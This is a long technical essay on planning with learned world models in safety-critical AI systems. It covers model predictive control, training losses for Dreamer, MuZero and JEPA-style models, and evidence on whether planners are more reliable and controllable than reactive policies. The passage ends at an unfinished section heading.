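# Planning with learned world models in safety-critical AI systems

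## How an agent plans with a learned predictive model

An AI system that plans with a learned world model predicts the outcomes of many possible courses of action before choosing one. The world model, nowadays usually a neural network, makes these predictions. It has learned from data how an environment changes from one moment to the next, given the current state and an action. The planner is the procedure that searches over sequences of actions, scores their predicted outcomes and picks the sequence with the best score.

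Researchers have built such systems for games, simulated robots and robot grippers that push and grasp objects. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and his company AMI Labs argue that the method makes agents reliable and controllable enough for factories, vehicles and medicine. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun named treating patients and controlling industrial processes and robots among the applications. These uses are safety-critical because a failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment.

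"Reliable" and "controllable" are used loosely in most of this debate, so they need testable definitions. A system is controllable if people can set its goals, change them and stop it from pursuing them, and if it stays within the limits they set. It is reliable if, under stated conditions, it does its task and its rate of dangerous failures stays below a stated limit.

### The loop

Sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image. An encoder combines it with earlier observations and actions into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the current situation and is much shorter than the image. The encoder needs the history because a single image is incomplete. For example, it can show where the car in front is but not how fast the gap is closing.

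The planner then proposes candidate action sequences. For each one, the world model predicts the next latent state, then predicts the state after that from its own prediction, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon. An objective scores every rollout. The planner also rejects any rollout that breaks a constraint, which is a condition a plan must meet whatever its score. The system carries out the first action of the best-scoring sequence that remains, discards the rest, takes a new observation and plans again.

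The agent carries out only the first action of its plan, discards the rest, and plans again from what it then observes. Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). It lets the agent use each new observation to correct its last prediction before the error carries through the whole plan. Some systems carry out the first few actions before they plan again, which saves computation but means the agent doesn't respond to new observations during those actions.

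### The planning problem in symbols

Write $o_t$ for the observation at time step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $h_t$ for the history of all observations up to now and all earlier actions. The encoder $e$ turns the history into the latent state, $s_t = e(h_t)$. The world model $f$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a prediction of the next latent state; a hat marks predictions. A cost $c$ says how badly a step serves the task, a function $g$ expresses the constraint (the plan meets it when $g \le 0$), and $H$ is the horizon. At every time step the planner solves

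$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \; + \; V(\hat s_{t+H})$$

subject to, for $k = 0,\dots,H-1$,

$$\hat s_t = e(h_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+k+1} = f(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad g(\hat s_{t+k+1}, a_{t+k}) \le 0 .$$

The objective consists of the sum and the optional term $V$, which estimates the cost of everything after the horizon. Many papers maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost, which changes only the sign.

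Two recent surveys, *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), write the model as a probability distribution $p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters, because one action may have several possible outcomes. The function $f$ above is the simple case with a single prediction. Wang and colleagues also warn against mistaking the latent state for the physical state. The latent state is a learned summary of the history, and a summary good enough to predict reward may omit the variable needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

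*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), a software platform for testing world models, states the planning problem with an objective that measures progress towards a goal state and no limit on which states the plan may pass through. Such a limit matters little for pushing a block around in a simulator, but a vehicle needs one. The constraint $g$ sets this limit only on *predicted* states, so whether the real vehicle keeps to it depends on the model error, the difference between what the model predicts and what happens.

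### An illustration: when to brake

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle drives at $v = 10$ m/s towards an obstacle 20 m ahead. It can brake at $b = 5$ m/s², so it needs $v^2/2b = 100/10 = 10$ metres and 2 seconds to stop. Its planner must choose when to brake.

Let a time step last 0.1 s. The state is the gap $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$, and the action $a$ is either 0 (keep speed) or 5 (brake). Until the vehicle stands still, the model is

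$$\hat d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.1\,v_t + 0.005\,a_t, \qquad \hat v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.1\,a_t .$$

The objective rewards progress, so it favours late braking. The constraint requires a gap of at least 2 m at all times, so $g = 2 - \hat d$. Over a horizon of 30 steps (3 seconds), five of the candidate plans compare as follows.

| Braking starts after | Driven before braking | Predicted gap at standstill | Meets the constraint |
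|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 10 m | yes |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 5 m | yes |
| 0.8 s | 8 m | 2 m | yes, with nothing to spare |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 0 m | no |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | collision | no |

The planner picks 0.8 s and carries out that plan's first action, keeping speed. It then measures the gap again and replans. The best plan begins with keeping speed in each of the first eight rounds. In the ninth round, the gap is 12 m, and every plan that meets the constraint begins with braking.

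With a horizon of 5 steps, the vehicle in this example would crash. At a gap of 7 m, a five-step rollout at full speed ends 2 m short of the obstacle and breaks no constraint, so the vehicle drives on. One step later, at 6 m, no sequence of five actions meets the constraint, and even full braking ends in a collision at about 6 m/s. The collision happens because the rollouts are too short, even though the model's predictions are correct. A horizon of 21 steps would be enough here, with one step for driving on and 20 for stopping. Alternatively, the planner can require the last state of each rollout to satisfy $\hat d \ge 2 + \hat v^2/10$, so that the vehicle could still stop in time from there.

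In the example, an operator who wants more caution can raise the margin from 2 m to 4 m, and the planner then brakes after 0.6 s without retraining. This is one part of being controllable. The other part is staying within the limit, which the planner does only as far as its predictions are accurate. The example assumes exact predictions, but a learned model would have to estimate the figure of 5 m/s² from driving data. A reliability claim would have the form "at most one collision in ten million stops, on dry roads, from at most 10 m/s", and the table contains no evidence for such a claim.

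### The loop at full size

The braking planner has two numbers for a state and two possible actions. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, a system built at Google that runs the same loop on camera images of simulated bodies, such as a pole swinging up on a cart, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". Each image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. The encoder reduces the history to a latent state of 230 numbers. At each decision, the planner draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions, rolls them out, keeps the best 100 and draws another 1,000 close to those. It runs ten such rounds, making 120,000 one-step predictions per decision, all in the latent space. PlaNet learns to reconstruct images during training but generates none while planning.

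Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned model, which gives a rough measure of how much model error lowers the score. On the cart and pole task, PlaNet scored 821 and the search with the true simulator scored 850. The widest gap was 832 against 964, in a task of bringing a simulated hand to a goal area, while on the cheetah task the learned model did no worse than the simulator (662 against 656). In these six tasks, then, planning with a model learned from images worked almost as well as planning with the true simulator. But the scores are rewards averaged over simulated episodes, so they hide the worst episodes, which a safety engineer would ask about.

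### Planners, reactive policies and the uses of a model

Most learned controllers do not perform this kind of search. A reactive policy is a learned mapping from observations to actions that runs without comparing predicted outcomes. LeCun (2022), in slides for an April colloquium, calls this the "Mode-1" cycle, in which an encoder extracts a state from the input and a policy module computes an action directly from that state.

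An agent can have a learned world model and still be a reactive policy. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes one such agent, trained to drive in a simulated car race. Two networks with about 4.8 million parameters between them learned to compress the images and predict what comes next. A controller with only 867 parameters mapped the compressed image and the predictor's internal state directly to steering, acceleration and braking. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, enough to count as solving the task, compared with 632 without the predictor, when it wobbled and missed corners. Even with the predictor, the agent never simulated alternative actions before choosing one, as Ha and Schmidhuber point out.

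Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model by what happens to its predictions. In planning, the system queries the model at run time to compare candidate actions, as in the MPC formula. In learning from imagination, developers train a policy on rollouts from the model, and the finished policy may never query the model again. Ha and Schmidhuber also did this, with a second agent that learned to dodge fireballs in a video game entirely inside the model's simulation and then played the real game. In evaluation, the model simulates situations for testing or ranking another system and issues no actions itself. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, has such a model for generating rare driving events. Wang and colleagues say the value of such a test depends on how independent the model is of the system under test and on whether its simulations cover the real operating conditions.

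The main alternative to planning is learning a policy from imagined experience. The same group at Google and its collaborators compared the two approaches in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019). The paper's agent, Dreamer, learns a world model much as PlaNet does but uses it to train a policy. At run time, Dreamer encodes the history into a latent state, and the policy chooses an action from that state without searching. After 5 million steps of experience, Dreamer averaged 823 across 20 simulated control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The best agent without a world model reached 786 after 100 million steps.

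The planner lost by a wide margin, but Dreamer differed from PlaNet in two ways. It used a policy trained in imagination instead of planning at run time, and it learned an estimate of the reward beyond its horizon ($V$ in the formula), whereas PlaNet's objective counted only the reward within 12 steps. Hafner and colleagues attribute short-sighted behaviour to fixed horizons, and the PlaNet paper had already proposed adding such an estimate to the planner. The result does show that having a good world model is not in itself a reason to plan at run time. One such reason is that a planner's safety margin is easy to change, for instance from 2 m to 4 m, whereas a policy trained in imagination has no such setting to edit. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy can also retain biases from the imagined experience long after the model is no longer in use.

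### Where the method came from

Little of this is new. Maes and colleagues trace the use of predictive models for decisions to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the equations by hand, and oil refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1980s. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with a separately trained "world model" in 1990. His 2018 paper with David Ha brought the idea into modern deep learning, and PlaNet and Dreamer followed within two years. In June 2022, LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* combined these ideas in a proposal for a general architecture. A perception module estimates the state, an actor proposes action sequences, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores them. The actor then outputs the first action or a short sequence. LeCun calls the process "akin to model-predictive control",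 dates its forward models to the optimal control of the 1950s, and does not claim to have originated any of the ideas. He added the aim of learning the world model largely by observation and using one configurable model across many tasks. In 2026 he founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build the architecture.

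## The case for planners over reactive policies

In his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun divides agents into reactive policies and planners. He classifies AMI Labs' systems as planners and today's language-model agents as reactive. Classifying language-model agents as reactive is correct only if language models cannot predict consequences.

LeCun proposed the planning architecture in a 2022 paper. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he presented it as a way to make AI controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". AMI Labs makes the same case on its website, where it describes agents that plan within safety guardrails.

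### The argument in steps

The slides and the website give the argument in fragments. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. An agent that predicts the outcome of an action before taking it can reject actions with bad predicted outcomes.
2. A planner's task is in its objective and not in its learned weights, so people can give it a new goal without retraining it.
3. People can add constraints while the system is in use, and the planner will reject plans that it predicts would break them.
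4. A planner's choice comes with a predicted outcome, which an overseer can inspect before the agent acts.
5. A reactive policy offers none of this.

Conclusion: agents for safety-critical uses should be planners.

The ability to reject bad actions is what would make a planner reliable. It assumes that the model is right about bad actions in particular, including those that seldom or never occur in its training data. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the candidate actions is dangerous, that the model wrongly passes a fraction $m$ of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly rejects a fraction $r$ of the safe ones. If the agent draws candidates at random until one passes, the share of dangerous actions among those it carries out is

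$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-r)} .$$

Suppose 10% of candidate actions are dangerous ($p$) and the model wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones ($r$). If the model misses 10% of the dangerous actions, they make up 1.2% of the actions that pass its check. If it misses half of them, they make up 5.8%. If it misses 90%, their share stays at 10%, because the check passes dangerous and safe actions equally often. A planner can do worse than these figures because it picks the action with the best predicted score rather than drawing at random, and a search through thousands of candidates can find the actions that the model is wrong about.

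A system is more controllable if it can be given a new goal without retraining. With a planner, the operator does this by changing the cost $c$ in the planning formula, leaving the encoder and the world model unchanged. This works only if the world model is accurate in the states that the new task leads through. The latent state must also contain the information that the new goal depends on. For example, a planner cannot sort parts by colour if its encoder has learned to ignore colour. People must also specify the goal correctly, which is a separate problem.

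A controllable system must also stay within set limits, and the case for planners relies on constraints to achieve this. In LeCun's architecture, these constraints are guardrail objectives, which his 2024 slides describe as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies them to every predicted state, and LeCun notes that it can plan for the worst case when the outcome is uncertain. "Immutable" presumably means that neither training nor the agent can alter these terms, so a limit that an operator sets at run time would be an additional term.

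But a guardrail cannot ensure safety by itself. The model has to predict accurately near the limit, where training data may be scarce because people avoid it. The planner in the slides also minimises guardrail costs together with the task cost, so a large gain on the task could outweigh a guardrail unless the designers make it a hard constraint. Research software offers little support for such constraints so far. Only one of the nine search methods in Maes and colleagues' platform accepts inequality constraints ($g \le 0$) on a plan's outcomes, while the other eight limit only the actions.

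Inspecting a plan would let an overseer predict the agent's behavior, provided the overseer can read the predicted outcome and the agent then does what it has shown. LeCun wants world models to predict abstract representations rather than generate video, which makes the outcome harder to read. The robot model V-JEPA 2-AC, which follows this design, predicts a grid of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers for each future frame, about 360,000 in all. Nobody can see a collision in those numbers unless a second network translates them into an image, and that network makes errors too. Also, if the agent replans after each step, an overseer who approves a ten-step plan has in effect approved only its first step.

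LeCun draws a stronger conclusion in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, calling prediction "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". The interview comes from an investor in his company, AMI Labs, which Gamble introduces as a portfolio company of the venture capital firm Zetta. LeCun also has a large stake in the claim, having raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

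The premises don't support the word "only". A thermostat is reliable without predicting anything, and a reactive policy is reliable too if its rate of dangerous failures is low enough. The fifth premise is also too strong, because developers can train a reactive policy to take its goal as an input and can add a separate check on its actions. It remains an empirical question how planners and reactive policies compare when both have good data and competent developers.

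### Comparisons in simulation

Maes and colleagues tested four planners and a reactive policy on two simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and in OGB-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The reactive policy, GCBC (goal-conditioned behavioural cloning), learned to copy an expert's action given the current image and a goal image.

| System | Type | Push-T success | OGB-Cube success |
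|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | reactive policy | 75% | 84% |
| LeWM | planner | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | planner | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | planner | 78% | 62% |
| TD-MPC2, trained offline | planner | 12% | 4% |

Each score comes from 50 attempts, so for most pairs in the table, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 7 to 9 percentage points. LeWM and DINO-WM are therefore probably better than the cloned policy, GCBC, on Push-T. On the cube task, GCBC is probably better than PLDM, but its differences from LeWM and DINO-WM are too small to tell which is better. The fairest comparison is between GCBC and DINO-WM, because both process images with the same frozen encoder, DINOv2. DINO-WM scores 17 points higher on Push-T and 2 points higher on the cube task.

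These tasks are short. The goal is an image from 25 steps later in the same recording, so the agent can certainly reach it, and has 50 steps to do so. The planners carry out each 25-step plan in full before planning again, so they plan at most twice per attempt and do without step-by-step correction, one of MPC's main attractions.

TD-MPC2's result is the most relevant to the claim that prediction brings reliability, because the system predicts outcomes and compares them but still fails almost every time. Its developers designed it to learn by acting, which would reveal when a promising action goes wrong, but here it was trained only on recordings. Maes and colleagues conjecture that its actions strayed outside the training data and caused wrong predictions, and their plot of its latent states shows such a drift. The same code did well on other simulated tasks when it could learn by trial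 and error, so a programming mistake is an unlikely explanation.

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested how the training data affects whether a planner or a reactive policy performs better. They compared the planner PLDM with five reactive policies on 23 datasets, in simulations where a point moves through rooms or mazes seen from above. With 3 million steps of good recordings from a two-room layout, PLDM came last, reaching the goal in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 86% to 100% for the reactive policies. The researchers suspect that a reactive policy benefits from good examples of how to reach a goal, whereas PLDM uses the recordings only to learn how the point moves.

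The ranking changed when the data got worse. In one test, the point had to pass through the door between the rooms, but the data no longer included any recordings of it doing so. PLDM's success rate fell to 34.4%, and four of the reactive policies fell further, to between 8% and 26%. The fifth, HILP, still succeeded every time because it learns to move in any chosen direction of its latent space, so short recordings from either room are enough. With only a few thousand steps of data, PLDM did best, at almost 50%.

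PLDM's clearest advantage was in mazes with unfamiliar layouts. After training on as few as five layouts, it still navigated new ones, while the reactive policies failed. All the methods reached 100% success when the layout stayed the same, so the change of layout caused the failures.

The group also tested the premise about new goals. They reversed the sign of PLDM's cost to change the task from reaching a point to escaping a pursuer, with no further training. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, which the group adapted by reversing its direction of movement. The other four policies could not be used because they accept only places to reach as goals. This supports a narrower version of the premise, that a reactive policy can take a new goal of the type it trained on, but a planner can also take a new type of goal if someone can write it as a cost.

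Evaluating the planner took about 100 times as long as evaluating the reactive policies. Sobal and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to more complex settings such as physical robots.

### Robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a comparison on physical robots. Researchers at Meta trained an encoder on about a million hours of video, froze it, then trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The recordings were not labeled with the arm's task or whether it succeeded. At run time, the planner receives an image of the goal, searches for the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the image, and replans after every action.

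The researchers compared this planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, with two others. Octo is a vision-language-action model, a type of reactive policy that maps camera images and an instruction or goal image to motor commands. Its developers had trained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Meta's researchers trained it further to copy the Franka recordings. The third system was another planner, with the video generator Cosmos as its world model. The tests took place in two laboratories that do not appear in the Franka recordings, with ten trials per task. The model's documentation on GitHub lists these success rates, which match the second laboratory's results for V-JEPA 2-AC:

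| System | Reach a point | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Pick and place cup | Pick and place box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo (reactive policy) | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Cosmos (planner) | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

With ten trials, 20% against 0% is two successes against none, which is no evidence of a difference. The result for picking and placing the cup, eight successes against one, is hard to explain by chance. In the other laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in eight of ten trials and grasped it in three, according to the JEPA Wiki, a secondary summary of the paper.

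The Cosmos planner also predicted outcomes and searched, but it did no better than Octo overall, so V-JEPA 2-AC's success must be due in large part to its particular model. It is harder to say how much planning contributed, because V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo also differ in their encoders and training data. Comparing V-JEPA 2-AC with a cloned policy that used the same encoder would have separated these effects, as the comparison between GCBC and DINO-WM does in the simulations.

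The researchers also made planning easier. For picking and placing, they divided the task into stages by giving the planner two intermediate images, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. The researchers also limited each action to a movement of about 13 cm, because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model was less reliable when predicting them.

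According to the JEPA Wiki, V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds to plan each action, with 800 candidate sequences in each of ten rounds of search. At that rate, the 18 actions of a pick-and-place trial need almost five minutes of computing. With Cosmos, at four minutes per action, they would need 72 minutes. *LaST1.0* (2026) reports 54.7 to 229 milliseconds per inference for three current reactive robot policies on one graphics card. That is 70 to 290 times faster than V-JEPA 2-AC, although the hardware may differ. An arm above a table can wait 16 seconds for its next command, but the vehicle in the braking example would travel 160 metres in that time.

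Gamble gives two further reasons to prefer world models to vision-language-action models. Demonstrations by human operators are expensive, but a world model can learn much of what it needs from ordinary video. A policy learned on one robot also transfers poorly to another, while knowledge of how objects fall or touch applies to any robot. The 62 hours of Franka recordings are good evidence for the first point but irrelevant to the second, because the researchers tested on the same type of arm.

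### Newer vision-language-action models

Octo came out in 2024, and later policies are stronger. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, NVIDIA's paper *Cosmos Policy* reports average success rates of 96.9% for the vision-language-action model π0.5, 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 98.5% for NVIDIA's own policy. A planner could therefore add almost nothing on these tasks under normal conditions.

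*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares six such systems on LIBERO-type tasks. Some are vision-language-action models and others are world-action models, which learn to predict future video along with actions. Their normal scores lie within 1.58 points of each other, but they differ much more in how well they handle disturbances and changed instructions. For a factory, these differences matter more than the normal score. No system is best on every measure.

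The spread is wider on physical robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 43.4% of attempts, averaged over four tasks. Further training with feedback from a world model raised this to 75.1%. The best competitor, π0.5, reached 61.4%, and the world-action model Fast-WAM scored below 43.4%. The improvement came from using a world model in training, as with Dreamer, and required no search at run time.

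Two other papers differ on whether prediction at run time helps. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a world-action model that learns to predict video in training but skips the prediction when it acts. It remained competitive with versions that predict the future before acting, and removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more than skipping it at run time. *iWAM* (2026) also finds Fast-WAM competitive in familiar conditions, but reports that it falls well behind on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. That agrees with the maze results, where prediction at run time was most useful in new layouts.

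Planning requires comparing alternatives, so a system that imagines one future and acts on it is not planning. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) comes somewhat closer, with a policy that "implicitly" plans over future trajectories. Its average success rate on a two-armed robot was 75.6%, compared with 35.6% for a policy built on the same video model. The gain was largest in tasks that need several coordinated steps, but each result is based on only 15 trials.

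*Verify2Act* (2026) tests the first premise, that an agent can reject bad actions before taking them. A vision-language model proposes a plan for a robot, a world model predicts the result, and a critic accepts or rejects the plan. In one case, the goal was to put a red block to the left of a blue one. The critic rejected the first plan because the world model did not predict that the red block would end up on the left. It accepted the second plan.

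The check's reliability depended on the quality of the world model. With a model called RLA-WM, the system found no acceptable plan within its allowed number of attempts in 38% of cases and carried out an unverified plan instead. These unverified plans succeeded in 67% of cases and the verified ones in 59%, so the critic's approval was not a useful predictor of success. In terms of the formula above, the check passed bad plans at about the same rate as good ones. Verification also added 24 seconds to a planning call that took 3.4 seconds without it. A safety-critical system that found no acceptable plan would have to stop or hand over to a fallback controller rather than act on an unverified plan.

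### Task success and safety

All of these comparisons count successes, so an attempt fails whether the arm stops short of the cup or knocks it off the table. A planner with 92 successes in 100 attempts could have caused eight collisions, while a policy with 75 successes could have harmlessly run out of time in the other 25. The reverse is just as possible, and success rates don't show which happened.

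Experimental results support part of the case for planners, since a system that can't do its task is not reliable. Planners with a suitable model have matched or outperformed cloned policies on simple manipulation and navigation tasks, particularly with little data or in unfamiliar layouts. Sobal and colleagues also showed that a planner can take a new type of goal without retraining. These results suggest that planning is worth developing for places that change often, such as a warehouse with movable shelves, but they don't show that a planner would injure fewer people there.

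The head-to-head comparisons with reactive policies did not test the premises about constraints and inspection. The planners minimised their distance to a goal, or maximised it in the escape task, with no limit on the states they passed through. The 13 cm cap on V-JEPA 2-AC's movements restricted its actions, not those states, and was meant to keep the model's predictions accurate. No one measured whether a person can foresee what the robot will do by looking at a predicted outcome.

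To test the safety argument directly, researchers could give the planner and the reactive policy the same task, mark a region the robot arm must not enter, and count how often the arm enters it under each system. They would then move the region and count again without retraining either system.

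## How the model is learned and how its errors grow

The case for planners requires the world model to predict the results of dangerous actions accurately, which depends first on how the model is trained. Developers adjust the model's parameters until a number called the loss is small on recorded experience. The loss determines what the latent state must contain, and information that doesn't help lower the loss can disappear from it. Some models are trained to reconstruct the observation, others to predict reward and value, and others to predict the next latent state.

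### Models that reconstruct observations

Dreamer, the agent that learns a policy from imagined experience, has a world model that must reconstruct what it observes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version. The latent state $s_t$ has two parts: a memory $u_t$, which summarises earlier images and actions, and a code $z_t$ for what the current image adds. Training goes through recorded sequences and repeats these steps:

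1. The model updates the memory $u_t$ from the previous memory, code and action.
2. From the memory alone, it guesses the code for the image it has not yet received. The guess is a probability distribution, $p(z_t \mid u_t)$.
3. The encoder receives the image $o_t$ and computes its own distribution, $q(z_t \mid u_t, o_t)$. The model draws the code $z_t$ from it.
4. From $s_t = (u_t, z_t)$, other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues ($n_t$).
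5. The training algorithm changes all the networks slightly to reduce the loss.

The loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$, summed over time steps, with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(n_t \mid s_t),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big).$$

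KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The operator sg holds its contents fixed, so $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the guess towards the encoder's code, and $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ moves the code towards the guess. A rollout has no future images, so the model skips the third step and continues from its own guesses. This works only if the guesses resemble the codes the encoder would have produced.

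An encoder trained to make its code easy to guess could reduce both KL terms by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch each term off once it falls below 1, so that training concentrates on $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$. They also found that how much simplification is acceptable depends on the scene. Complex 3D scenes contain much detail that is irrelevant to control, while in some games with static backgrounds a few pixels can matter.

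According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the image term forces all information about the observation through the latent state. In practice the latent state is too small to hold everything, and a typical image loss weights every pixel equally. A distant child who covers 4 × 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, or 0.4% of the pixels, therefore gets the same weight as a leaf of that size. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which a predictable but irrelevant background took up a model's capacity and hurt its performance.

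Reconstruction lets people see what the model predicts. Given five images and a list of actions, Dreamer's model generated 45 further frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. But a realistic video can show the wrong consequence of an action, so an overseer cannot judge a plan by how realistic its frames look.

### Models that predict reward and value

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans by searching a tree of possible moves. Its world model predicts only what the search uses: the immediate reward, the value (the total reward expected from a state onwards) and the policy (how promising each next move is). The model is not trained to reconstruct observations.

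To train it, the algorithm picks a position from a stored game and encodes the observations up to that point. It then feeds the model the next five actions from the recording, one at a time, and each prediction starts from the model's previous latent state. The loss compares the outputs at every step with their targets:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r_k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, \hat v_k) + \ell^\pi(\pi_{t+k}, \hat\pi_k)\Big] + w\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

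Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. The value target $y_{t+k}$ is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that, with later rewards counting for less. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ records how often the search tried each move. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small.

This loss trains the model for *value equivalence*, meaning that a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment when both start from the same point. The latent state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen. Training this way was enough to match AlphaZero, an earlier system with the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi. TD-MPC2, which failed in the offline test on Push-T, likewise has no image decoder. It uses predicted rewards and values to search over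 continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints.

A value-equivalent model can omit information needed for safety. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each box it delivers. In one situation the aisle is empty, and in another a worker stands half a metre from the robot's path. If every sequence of actions earns the same reward in both, the encoder may give them the same latent state. The operator later adds a constraint, $g$, to keep the robot at least one metre away from people. Because $g$ is a function of the latent state, it returns the same value for both situations, and the planner cannot obey the constraint without a new encoder.

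Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency, where the latent state determines the reward of every plan, from safety sufficiency, where it determines which plans break a constraint. A large penalty for hitting people would force the model to represent the worker to some extent, because collisions would then change the value. The model could still lose the exact distance at which the robot passes the worker, since a near miss carries no penalty. Operators can therefore add a constraint without retraining only if the original training kept the relevant quantities in the latent state.

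### Models that predict in latent space

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design LeCun favours, can learn without reconstructing images or using rewards. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example, the LeWM planner from the Push-T comparison. It has about 15 million parameters and can be trained on one graphics card in a few hours.

The training data are videos with the actions that accompanied them. The encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers. The predictor receives these lists for the last few frames, together with the actions, and predicts the list for the next frame. The encoder then processes the real next frame, and the prediction loss is the squared distance between the two:

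$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = \|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|^2 .$$

Since the encoder produces the target as well as the input, this loss has a useless solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same list, say 192 zeros, the predictor can reduce the loss to zero by always outputting zeros. Researchers call this failure collapse. A planner with a collapsed model would score every plan equally, because every predicted state would be identical to the goal.

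Earlier systems avoided collapse in several ways. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen. Other models compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder and stop gradients from flowing through that copy. PLDM uses a loss with seven terms, which makes its training noisy and hard to tune.

LeWM needs only one additional term, SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in *LeJEPA* (2025). It pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so the algorithm projects the latent states onto 1,024 random lines and tests on each line whether they follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike on every line and a large penalty. The full loss is

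$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\;\mathrm{SIGReg}.$$

SIGReg requires the latent states to vary, but it does not specify which features of the world they should represent. The prediction loss favours features that are easy to predict. This helps the model leave out irrelevant detail, such as the movement of leaves, as LeCun intends, but the model may also leave out which way a pedestrian will turn, because that is hard to predict too.

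Maes and colleagues tested what LeWM retains by training small networks, called probes, to read physical quantities from its latent state. In Push-T, a linear probe's estimates of the block's angle correlated with the true angle at 0.90, compared with 0.98 for DINO-WM and 0.75 for PLDM. A more flexible probe raised LeWM's figure to 0.99, so the latent state contained the angle, but a linear probe could not fully recover it. When the researchers turned predicted states into images for the cube task, the images showed the overall scene correctly but lost some finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, which can determine whether the arm grips an object or knocks it over.

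The Gaussian target can also suit an environment poorly. LeWM did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM in the simplest environment, where a point moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of an environment with so few variables cannot easily match a Gaussian that spreads equally in every direction of a high-dimensional space.

The planner minimizes the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal image. A single image shows no motion, so this distance does not distinguish an arm that stops at the goal from one that passes through it at full speed. A designer would have to limit the speed separately.

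The families overlap. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), for instance, is a version of Dreamer that predicts a representation of the next observation and does not use reconstruction.

### When a latent state contains the true variables

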